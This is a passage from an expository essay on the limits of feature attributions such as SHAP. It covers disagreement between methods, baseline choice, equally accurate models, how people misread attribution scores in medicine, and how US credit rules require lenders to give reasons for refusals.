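Here I measures how much information one quantity carries about another, D is 1 if the cell was disturbed, G is the gene that was turned down, and f(G) is the prediction. In words, the prediction depends on whether the cell was disturbed but, among disturbed cells, not on which gene was turned down.

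Attributions don't show whether the effects a model has learned match the real ones. Suppose the model has one yes-or-no column per gene, recording whether that gene is turned down, and computes 10 times the sum of the columns. In a cell where P is turned down, P has a marginal SHAP value of 7.5. Q and R have the same value in the cells where they are turned down. A biologist could easily conclude that all three genes strongly suppress the measured gene, but turning down P lowers the measured gene's activity by 1, and turning down Q does nothing.

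Raskutti and colleagues describe a check that compares the model's error with the best constant prediction's error. The comparison has to exclude undisturbed cells, because a constant can't separate them from the disturbed ones and the model's error would be much lower. Among the disturbed cells, the model and the constant 10 both have an error of about 0.67, so the model predicts only about as well as a constant.

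A gene's real effect may also be indirect. Suppose gene P regulates gene M, and M regulates gene J. Turning down P changes J, and a model can learn to predict that change even though P never acts on J itself. Randomly assigning which gene is turned down in each cell establishes that P affects J, but not whether it does so directly or through M.

Raskutti and colleagues define a direct effect by comparing disturbed and undisturbed cells in which all the other genes are equally active. They suggest this is closer to what drug developers need, since P may not be an effective target for changing J if it has no direct effect on J. I think this is too strong. A drug that acted on P would still change J through M, just as a drug can prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure. The direct effect matters more for describing the mechanism, or for a developer concerned about M's other effects.

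As in the earlier mediator example, the comparison also goes wrong if something unmeasured, such as the cell's age, affects both M and J, because comparing cells that happen to have the same M is not the same as setting M.

### Changing the step itself

Intervening on the intermediate step avoids that mistake. This is fairly easy in a neural network, because a researcher can set any unit to any value and rerun the same prompt with everything else the same. She can also observe every quantity that influences the unit, so hidden variables are not a concern. Setting the Texas units to California is an example.

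Switching off a neuron is more informative when it has a visible effect than when it doesn't. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Switching off one neuron may therefore have no visible effect even if that neuron contributes to the answer, much as a predictor with a near-duplicate can have a LOCO score near zero.

Cells are harder to experiment on. Measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so biologists have to compare groups of cells, and they can't hold thousands of genes fixed at once. They can still test particular steps in a mechanism. To separate the effect of a gene from the effect of the procedure, they can put some cells through the whole procedure without turning down any gene. To find out whether P acts on J through M, they can fix the activity of M with a second intervention and see whether turning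 down P still changes J.

An evaluator reading a mechanistic claim should check whether the researchers changed the proposed step inside the model, predicted the result beforehand, and ran a control in which they changed something unrelated. These tests require access to the model's internal activity, which outside auditors of a company's model often don't have. Without it, auditors can still test how the outputs respond to the inputs, but they should treat any explanation of the steps in between as a hypothesis.

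## Whether the answer survives a change of method, baseline or model

An attribution in an audit file usually comes from one method, one baseline and one trained model. Another analyst could have chosen each of these differently for equally good reasons. If a different choice would reverse the ranking of features, an evaluator shouldn't base a decision on that ranking without knowing why the analyst made the original choice.

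### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one attribution method on a prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. All but one thought raw scores from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

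Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose that one method ranks a defendant's predictors as prior offences (+), age (−), sex (+), and another ranks them as age (−), prior offences (−), sex (+). The measures then give:

| Measure | What it compares | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top predictors that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
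| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

The study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the predictor's value. Its four datasets contained 4,937 defendants with COMPAS risk scores, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles, and photographs.

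For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it compared the top five of only seven predictors, and two random lists of five would share about 3.6 on average. The methods disagreed more on the German data, which has 20 predictors, and more still on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

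In every model of the tabular data tested with gradients, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, and the two pairs disagreed with each other. The formulas for a linear model show why. The gradient for a predictor is its coefficient, and SmoothGrad's averaging leaves it unchanged. Gradient × input is the coefficient times the predictor's value, and so is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The first pair therefore measures how fast the output changes with the predictor, while the second measures how much the predictor's value changes the output compared with a value of zero.

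Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a newer paper behind it (33%) and that one explanation matched their intuition (32%). The second reason is worrying because an explanation chosen for matching someone's beliefs can't correct those beliefs. Of the 14 people who had seen such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

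### Whether the methods should agree at all

Sarpong and Commey argue that the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree. The pattern of agreement among the gradient methods supports this argument. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly attributes disagreement to how methods fill in unknown predictors and how they treat interactions, and it looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

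The reply is a better defense of the methods than of the people who use them. If a lender tells an applicant that income was "the most important factor", the applicant can't tell which quantity the lender computed. Once an analyst states the question, much of the disagreement between methods no longer matters, because most of the methods answer a different question.

Some disagreement remains even then. To find it, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same predictors, then comparing their value functions and baselines and measuring how much of the difference comes from using too few samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real conflict.

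Agreement between methods also needs scrutiny. The gradient and SmoothGrad are so similar that their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but it changes the model, and the resulting agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are right.

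### Changing the baseline

Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct if their baselines differ. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, however, had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and thought the prediction could be trusted only with the first explanation.

Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the lender approves scores of 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 12 scores 26, so the lender refuses her. Multiplying each coefficient by the predictor's distance from its baseline average gives these marginal SHAP values:

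| Baseline | Average income | Average debt | Average score | SHAP for income | SHAP for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 14 | 12 | +10 | +4 |
| Approved applicants | 55 | 6 | 43 | −5 | −12 |
| Zero for both | 0 | 0 | 0 | +50 | −24 |

Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant's income and debt both count in her favour, which doesn't help her understand the refusal. Compared with approved applicants, both count against her, and debt matters most. The model, applicant and method are the same in every row.

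The choice of baseline matters for neural networks too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and co-authors in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most predictors' attributions. They argue that this is a fault only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. That seems right, and it means a SHAP value is incomplete without a stated baseline.

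Sampling adds a smaller error. If the software uses 100 randomly chosen applicants as its baseline, and incomes have a standard deviation of 20, the sample's average income will typically be off by about 2. The SHAP value for income will be off by the same amount.

### Equally accurate models

The choice of model can also change the attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of the comparisons. Rankings usually agreed well between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but often did not between tree-based and linear models.

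Under the paper's definition, two models make "the same predictions" if they give the same yes-or-no answers. One model might put a defendant's risk at 55% and another at 95%, and both would call him high-risk. Given the same baseline, SHAP gives the same attributions to models whose outputs match on every input, so different attributions show that the models' outputs differ somewhere. SHAP may be describing each model correctly, but the defendant would still get a different reason depending on which model the court had bought.

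A small example shows how far apart good models can be. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 each have mean 0 and variance 1. x1 and x2 are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and x3 is independent of both. The outcome is x1 + x2 + x3 plus noise with variance 1. The table gives each predictor's reliance score, which is Fisher and colleagues' ratio of the error after shuffling to the original error:

| Model | Squared error | x1 | x2 | x3 |
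|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2·x1 + x3 | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2·x2 + x3 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

The models' errors differ by only 2%, yet x1 can rank first, last or level with the others. If a lender approves everyone with a positive prediction and the variables are normally distributed, the last two models also disagree on 4% of applicants. Disagreement about individual cases between equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. It may give a refused applicant a reason to contest the decision.

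Fisher and colleagues' answer is to report a range instead of one score. They choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model whose accuracy serves as a benchmark. Every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's belongs to the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance score in that set:

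$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}L(f)\le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

$$\mathrm{MCR}(\epsilon)=\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

Here 𝓕 is the class of models, L is the loss and MR is the reliance score. In the example, with linear models, the best model as the reference and ε = 0.02, MR ranges from about 1 to 8.8 for both x1 and x2. For x3 it ranges from about 2.7 to 3.2, so every good linear model has to use x3. Shuffling x1 and x2 together gives a range of about 8.3 to 9.4. A developer could therefore drop either near-duplicate with little increase in loss, but not both.

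Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County. They considered a flexible class of models that predict the COMPAS violence score, and allowed an error about 10% above the reference model's. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Reporting a range partly answers Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis, because it covers many models that closely match COMPAS.

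Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, and a smaller one than the other three predictors. This assumes that the class of models they studied contains an accurate model that relies on each group of predictors as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can check. They acknowledge that prior offences may also be a proxy for race where police arrest some groups more often, so a low importance score for race doesn't settle whether the system is fair.

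The range depends on ε and on the class of models, and a large ε can make almost any predictor look unnecessary. Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem.

### Averaging the models or averaging the scores

A scientist who wants one answer from many models can average their importance scores, or average their predictions and score the combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue for combining the models in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*. In the near-duplicates example, the average of 2·x1 + x3 and 2·x2 + x3 is x1 + x2 + x3, the best possible model, in which all three predictors score 3.0. Averaging the two models' scores instead gives 4.9 for x1, 4.9 for x2 and 3.0 for x3, which wrongly puts x3 last.

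Their general argument concerns excess error, the amount by which a trained model does worse than the best possible one. If the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average prediction has none. Averaging the scores keeps the excess error of each separate model. For LOCO with squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive:

$$\psi_{\text{ens}}-\psi_\star \approx \Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big)\,(\psi_{\text{sub}}-\psi_\star)$$

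ψ⋆ is the true importance, ψ_ens is the combined model's score, and ψ_sub is the average of the separate scores. B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, combining the models leaves 55% of the error. The formula omits the error from a limited test set. It also needs any error that all the models share to be the same with and without the predictor, since averaging can't remove shared errors.

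On three simulated problems with 20 predictors, using random forests and neural networks, scoring the combined model made LOCO and SAGE scores more accurate and better at separating relevant from irrelevant predictors. Another test used data from 572 breast cancer patients, with ten genes that earlier research had linked to the cancer's subtypes kept intact and 40 others shuffled across patients. The combined model's LOCO scores recovered the ten genes faster.

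They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. Ten combined models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the separate models. Both approaches ranked leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, among the top proteins. Only the combined model gave clear scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins related to insulin. This result is weaker evidence than the gene test because nobody knows the correct ranking, though other research links both proteins to body fat.

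The advantage depends on the method. Combining the models made little difference to permutation importance and conditional permutation importance in these tests. Both methods run the same model on the original and the altered data, so much of the model's excess error cancels. But the correlations in the simulated problems were 0.3 at most, and the near-duplicates show that permutation scores can differ a lot when predictors overlap more. The two approaches give identical results for Integrated Gradients, because its formula is linear in the model. They also give identical SHAP values for a single prediction if the baseline is the same, but average absolute SHAP values may differ because two models can give a predictor opposite signs.

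Combining models suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data. An auditor of a lender's model needs scores from the model the lender uses, because an average of ten other models may rely on different predictors. A party who supplies both a model and its explanation can make the explanation look harmless, so an evaluator should compute the explanation independently.

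## Whether people read attributions correctly

Readers can misinterpret a score in three ways, even if it stays much the same when the method, baseline or model changes. They may take a high score to mean that the feature causes the outcome, and so see a high score for heart rate as a reason to slow the patient's heart. They may take a small score to mean that a feature has no effect. Or they may decide that a model is sound because its explanation makes sense.

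### What data scientists make of the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company some census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. Five got SHAP plots. The other six got a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per predictor, so its plots show the model itself. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made predictions spike at that age.

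Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age. Another saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three noticed that two education columns contained the same information. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their own understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

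A survey of 197 data scientists tested understanding more directly. After a tutorial on the tool, each person described what the axes of its plots meant. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many in the second group thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. For plots of importance over the whole dataset, 1.9% were accurate. These figures combine the two tools, but SHAP users did worse on the multiple-choice questions.

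The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half the participants so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't ignoring the plots. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as everyone else did. One of them looked at the scrambled explanation, made up a story about a married college graduate with a full-time job, and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

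People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found a similar difference. Novices used the tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously. An evaluator should therefore ask who interpreted the attributions as well as who computed them.

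### Whether attributions improve decisions

Someone who can't explain a plot's axis might still make better decisions with the plot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports on a randomised trial of this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Every clinician saw some cases with no AI, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half also got explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

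| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Clinicians lost 11 points with the biased model, and explanations recovered about 2 of them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI. Some explanations showed the model relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and clinicians still didn't recover the lost points. The maps in the dog-breed experiment had a similarly weak effect.

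Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it could come from practice because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order.

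Reviews also find small or mixed effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heat maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the properties of the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

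*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants across both groups), but only slightly better than people who had the prediction alone (7,706 participants across both groups). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. Attributions did not differ significantly from counterfactual explanations or from explanations that show similar cases.

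These averages don't show that explanations are useless. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time. An explanation can improve on that only by helping the reader tell which predictions are wrong. Few attributions are designed to do this, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people do it. For the same reason, an explanation that makes people trust a model more isn't necessarily helping them. In two of the studies of clinicians, explanations of incorrect advice appropriately made people trust the AI less.

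### Reading a score as a cause

Even researchers who warn against reading attributions as causal effects can do so themselves. In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain and trained a random forest to predict severe disability or death after three months. In a methods section called "SHAP and causal inference analysis", they state that SHAP does not infer causality. But in their results they write that a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 37 °C and a body mass index above 30 "all elevated the risk of poor outcome". A doctor could easily take that sentence as a reason to give a drug that slows the heart.

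The data give little support for such a treatment. The average heart rate was 85 among patients who did badly and 80 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). A fast heart rate may also be a sign of a severe bleed rather than a cause of disability. The researchers drew a causal diagram but used it only to suggest hypotheses. To support a causal reading, they would have had to justify the diagram and adjust for the confounders it implied.

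Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*. They predicted live births from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment, and SHAP ranked the woman's age and embryo quality highest. In a section called "Interpretability versus causality", they explain that a high score is not evidence that changing a predictor would change the chance of a birth, for reasons including confounding and correlated predictors. Even so, they write elsewhere that age "exerted a greater impact" than embryo quality on differences between patients.

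People can also read a list of top predictors causally when the text contains no causal verbs. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, discuss a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care. SHAP ranked sedative use among its most influential predictors. But sedated patients may be sicker, or have more catheters through which bacteria can enter, so withholding sedatives might not prevent infections. Zhang and colleagues warn that SHAP scores may reflect associations, confounding or data artefacts. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

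Nobody seems to have measured how common the confusion is in published papers. Examples like these show that the problem exists, but not whether it affects 5% of papers or 50%. A good count would take a defined sample of papers from a database, have two people independently classify each sentence about an attribution as causal or not, and record whether the paper gave a causal justification.

Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies from 2021 to 2026 that used machine learning to detect or predict chronic kidney disease. They searched Scopus, and two of them independently screened the records. They recorded whether each study named an explanation method and whether clinicians had validated the explanations.

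Only 16 of the 169 studies reported any explanation method. Five used SHAP, two used SHAP with LIME, one used feature importance alone, and eight used other approaches, such as models that are interpretable by design. None comprehensively tested whether clinicians found the explanations accurate and useful. The review didn't record which studies used causal wording, so we can't tell from it how many of the 16 misread their scores. But most studies in this field will probably give an evaluator no attributions to interpret. The review searched only one database and may have missed some studies, though probably not enough to change that.

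### Reading a small score as no effect

Readers often see a bar chart that ranks the predictors by their average absolute SHAP value. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls such charts makeshift, because the underlying methods explain single predictions and weren't designed to describe a whole model. Lundberg co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced SHAP.

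An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a hospital's model adds 30 percentage points to the predicted risk of anyone with a rare allergy, which 1 patient in 100 has, and 2 points to the risk of smokers, who are half of all patients. Patients with the allergy get a SHAP value of 29.7 for it, and everyone else gets −0.3, so the average absolute value is about 0.6. Smokers get +1 and non-smokers get −1, so the average absolute value for smoking is 1. The allergy ranks below smoking, although it has a far larger effect on the predictions for patients who have it.

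A predictor can also score low because another column contains the same information, as the two education columns did. For example, the fertility study's chart gives embryo quality a score of 0.451 and the number of embryos transferred a score of 0.143, but the quality grade already includes the number. Grades 1 and 3 mean one embryo was transferred, and grades 2, 4 and 5 mean two were. The training data confirm this, since the 462 cycles with grade 1 and 1,242 with grade 3 make up exactly the 1,704 cycles with one embryo.

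The number of embryos adds no information to the grade, and its score mainly reflects how often the model happened to use that column instead of the grade. The chart doesn't show how much the choice between transferring one embryo and two matters, but a patient who saw it might conclude that the choice hardly matters. Fu and colleagues explain how the grade works, but a reader who sees only the chart will not know about the overlap.

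Small scores are especially easy to misread when the question is about discrimination. One participant in the survey by Kaur and colleagues concluded from the SHAP plots that the model "does not seem to be very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias". But the model could still treat groups differently by using proxies such as occupation or marital status. Even if it didn't use them, its error rates could differ between groups.

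### Reading a plausible explanation as proof

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations lead people to trust an AI even when its advice is wrong. In the survey of data scientists, people who were more confident that the explanations were reasonable also rated the model higher for deployment, even after the researchers controlled for experience and skill at reading the plots. This is only an association from an unplanned analysis, but it is what we would expect if people were judging the model by how plausible its explanation was.

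Plausibility is weak evidence because bad models can have plausible explanations. For example, doctors diagnose kidney disease partly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and many of the models in the kidney review use creatinine to predict a diagnosis that the patient already has. If creatinine ranks highest, the ranking will look medically sensible, but the model may only have learned how the disease is defined. Of the 169 studies, 122 detected existing disease rather than predicting future disease. Suleiman and colleagues judged that 164 had a high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models, and that none had a low risk.

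The fertility study makes a milder version of the mistake. It says that the model's reliance on established factors such as age, as shown by SHAP, supports the "biological plausibility of its predictions". That is fair if it means only that the model isn't doing anything obviously strange. But the paper's better evidence is that the model still performed reasonably well on patients treated in later years, which doesn't depend on SHAP.

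Implausible explanations may not make people reconsider either. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* quotes an account of a data scientist who explained counterintuitive importance scores to colleagues by reminding them that models don't approach data as humans do and use "a lot of complex math". If people take sensible scores as evidence that a model works and strange ones as evidence that it has found something new, no score can make them doubt it. An evaluator can guard against this by asking the developers to write down, before they see the attributions, which results would make them doubt the model.

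### What reporting rules and disclaimers can do

The two main sets of guidance for researchers who develop clinical prediction models are TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what a paper should report, and PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging a study's risk of bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, both cover topics such as how researchers prepared the data, why they chose a model, how accurate its predicted risks are, whether it is fair, and what its limitations are. They focus on complete reporting and bias rather than on how to interpret the model. The brain haemorrhage study and the fertility study both followed the TRIPOD guidance for AI but still used causal wording.

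Zhang and colleagues propose three further checks:

- **An interpretability checkpoint:** researchers confirm that the explanations are clinically coherent, both for single patients and for the whole model.
- **Stability testing:** they repeat the SHAP calculation, for example on 1,000 resampled datasets, and flag the model if the top predictors keep changing places.
- **Causal plausibility:** they compare the influential predictors with medical knowledge, ideally with a causal diagram, and the model fails if it depends mainly on predictors with no plausible mechanism.

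Stability testing would catch rankings that depend on chance, but a confounded predictor can rank first every time. The plausibility check is riskier because it could write the mistake of trusting plausible explanations into the rules. It could reject a good diabetes model for using a suppressor variable, such as what the patient had for breakfast. It could also approve a model whose top predictor is plausible but confounded, such as heart rate after a brain haemorrhage.

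Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that asks researchers to report the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the value function and baseline. This information would let a specialist reproduce the scores and interpret them properly, but it would probably be of little help to a clinician who doesn't know what a value function is.

Authors who want to prevent a causal reading usually just add a disclaimer, and there seems to be no experiment on whether this works. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Very few of the data scientists in the survey could describe the scores accurately, even after a tutorial. Luo and colleagues wrote their own disclaimer and still used causal language in the results. A simple, direct test would be to show clinicians the same SHAP plot with or without the disclaimer and ask whether lowering a patient's heart rate would improve her chances.

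Until someone runs that test, changing the sentence that misleads people makes more sense than adding a warning elsewhere in the paper. "A heart rate above 90 elevated the risk" could become "the model predicted a higher risk for patients whose heart rate was above 90". An evaluator can make the same substitution when reading a report and then check whether its recommendations still follow.

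## What regulators and courts ask of an explanation

A lender that words an attribution carelessly in a refusal letter may break the law. Several laws and supervisory rules now require organisations to explain what their models do, but their requirements differ. Some require organisations to give the factors a model used, which an attribution can supply. Others require information that lets a person challenge a decision, or proof that a bank's staff understand a model, and an attribution is at best a small part of that.

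### Reasons for refusing credit

In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or worsen its terms. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

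The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the regulation, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may list only factors in that system and may not leave out a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

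So the lender has to work out which inputs did most to lower this applicant's score. The answer is a claim about the model, so the lender doesn't have to show that old cars cause defaults, or even that they are associated with them. Of the rules in this section, this one fits attributions best.

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of a group, and pick the factors where she falls furthest short. The group can be all applicants, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Take the earlier lender, whose score is income minus twice the debt, and the applicant it refused with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and a score of 26, just below the pass mark of 30. Suppose the applicants who only just passed had an average income of 46 and an average debt of 8:

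| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Her income points against the group | Her debt points against the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 14 | +10 | +4 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 46 | 8 | +4 | −8 |

When a score is the sum of points for each factor, these differences are exactly the marginal SHAP values with that group as the baseline, so a lender who uses SHAP this way is following a method the CFPB already accepts.

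The reasons still depend on the comparison group. As before, comparing her with all applicants produces no reason. Comparing her with people who only just passed gives debt as the only reason, which is more useful to her because these are the people she has to match. Comparing her with everyone the lender approved, as in the earlier example, would count her income against her too. The commentary doesn't list that group, and it would be a poor choice here because people with lower incomes than hers have passed.

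### Turning SHAP values into reasons

A machine learning model usually has no separate points for each factor, so a lender needs some rule for dividing up the score. With SHAP, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the baseline, such as applicants who only just passed.
2. Calculate the marginal SHAP value of each predictor for the refused applicant.
3. Match each predictor to a phrase that she will understand, such as "balances on credit cards", and add up the values of predictors that share a phrase.
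4. List up to four phrases, starting with the most negative total.

The marginal version matters in step 2 because conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero attribution to a predictor that the model ignores, as it did with body mass index. A letter based on conditional SHAP could therefore name a factor that the lender never scored, which the commentary forbids.

Step 3 prevents the opposite mistake. Suppose three columns record card balances in slightly different ways, and each has a SHAP value of −3. Missed payments have −8, length of credit history −6, recent applications −5 and income −4. A lender whose letter lists only the four lowest values will leave out card balances, a principal reason, although the three columns together lowered the score by 9, more than any other factor.

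SHAP values can also be correct but explain the wrong step of the lending decision. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, for example, the letter must name the bankruptcy, even if the scoring model doesn't use it. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score that they obtained from a credit agency. The CFPB's commentary warns that this disclosure doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because those factors explain the agency's score and not the lender's decision.

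The regulation doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The letter may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". This protects lenders from the sceptics' objection that a negative SHAP value doesn't show which direction of change would help. "Income" can be an accurate reason even if a small rise in income would lower the score.

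But it makes the letter less useful. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which quotes a 1976 Senate report, Congress wanted applicants to be able to improve their credit status, or to correct the mistake if a lender had used wrong information. A list of factors helps applicants correct mistakes because it tells them which records to check. But to improve their credit status, they need to know what would have changed the result.

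### What remains of the bureau's guidance on algorithms

The 2022 circular, which is no longer in force, told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A footnote noted that methods for explaining a finished model only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms when its reasons are inaccurate.

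The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and had not reinstated either by June 2026, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covered dozens of documents and gave general reasons. The bureau said that it wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the cost of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that reliance on the old guidance didn't justify keeping it. It didn't claim that either circular had misread the law, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

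The duty has hardly changed, because the 2022 circular mostly quoted the regulation and its commentary, which still require accurate reasons. A lender whose SHAP values misdescribe its model can't satisfy them, with or without the footnote. The bigger change is in who might notice a violation. The bureau announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the statutes require, and pointed to other federal regulators and the states, whose powers overlap with its own.

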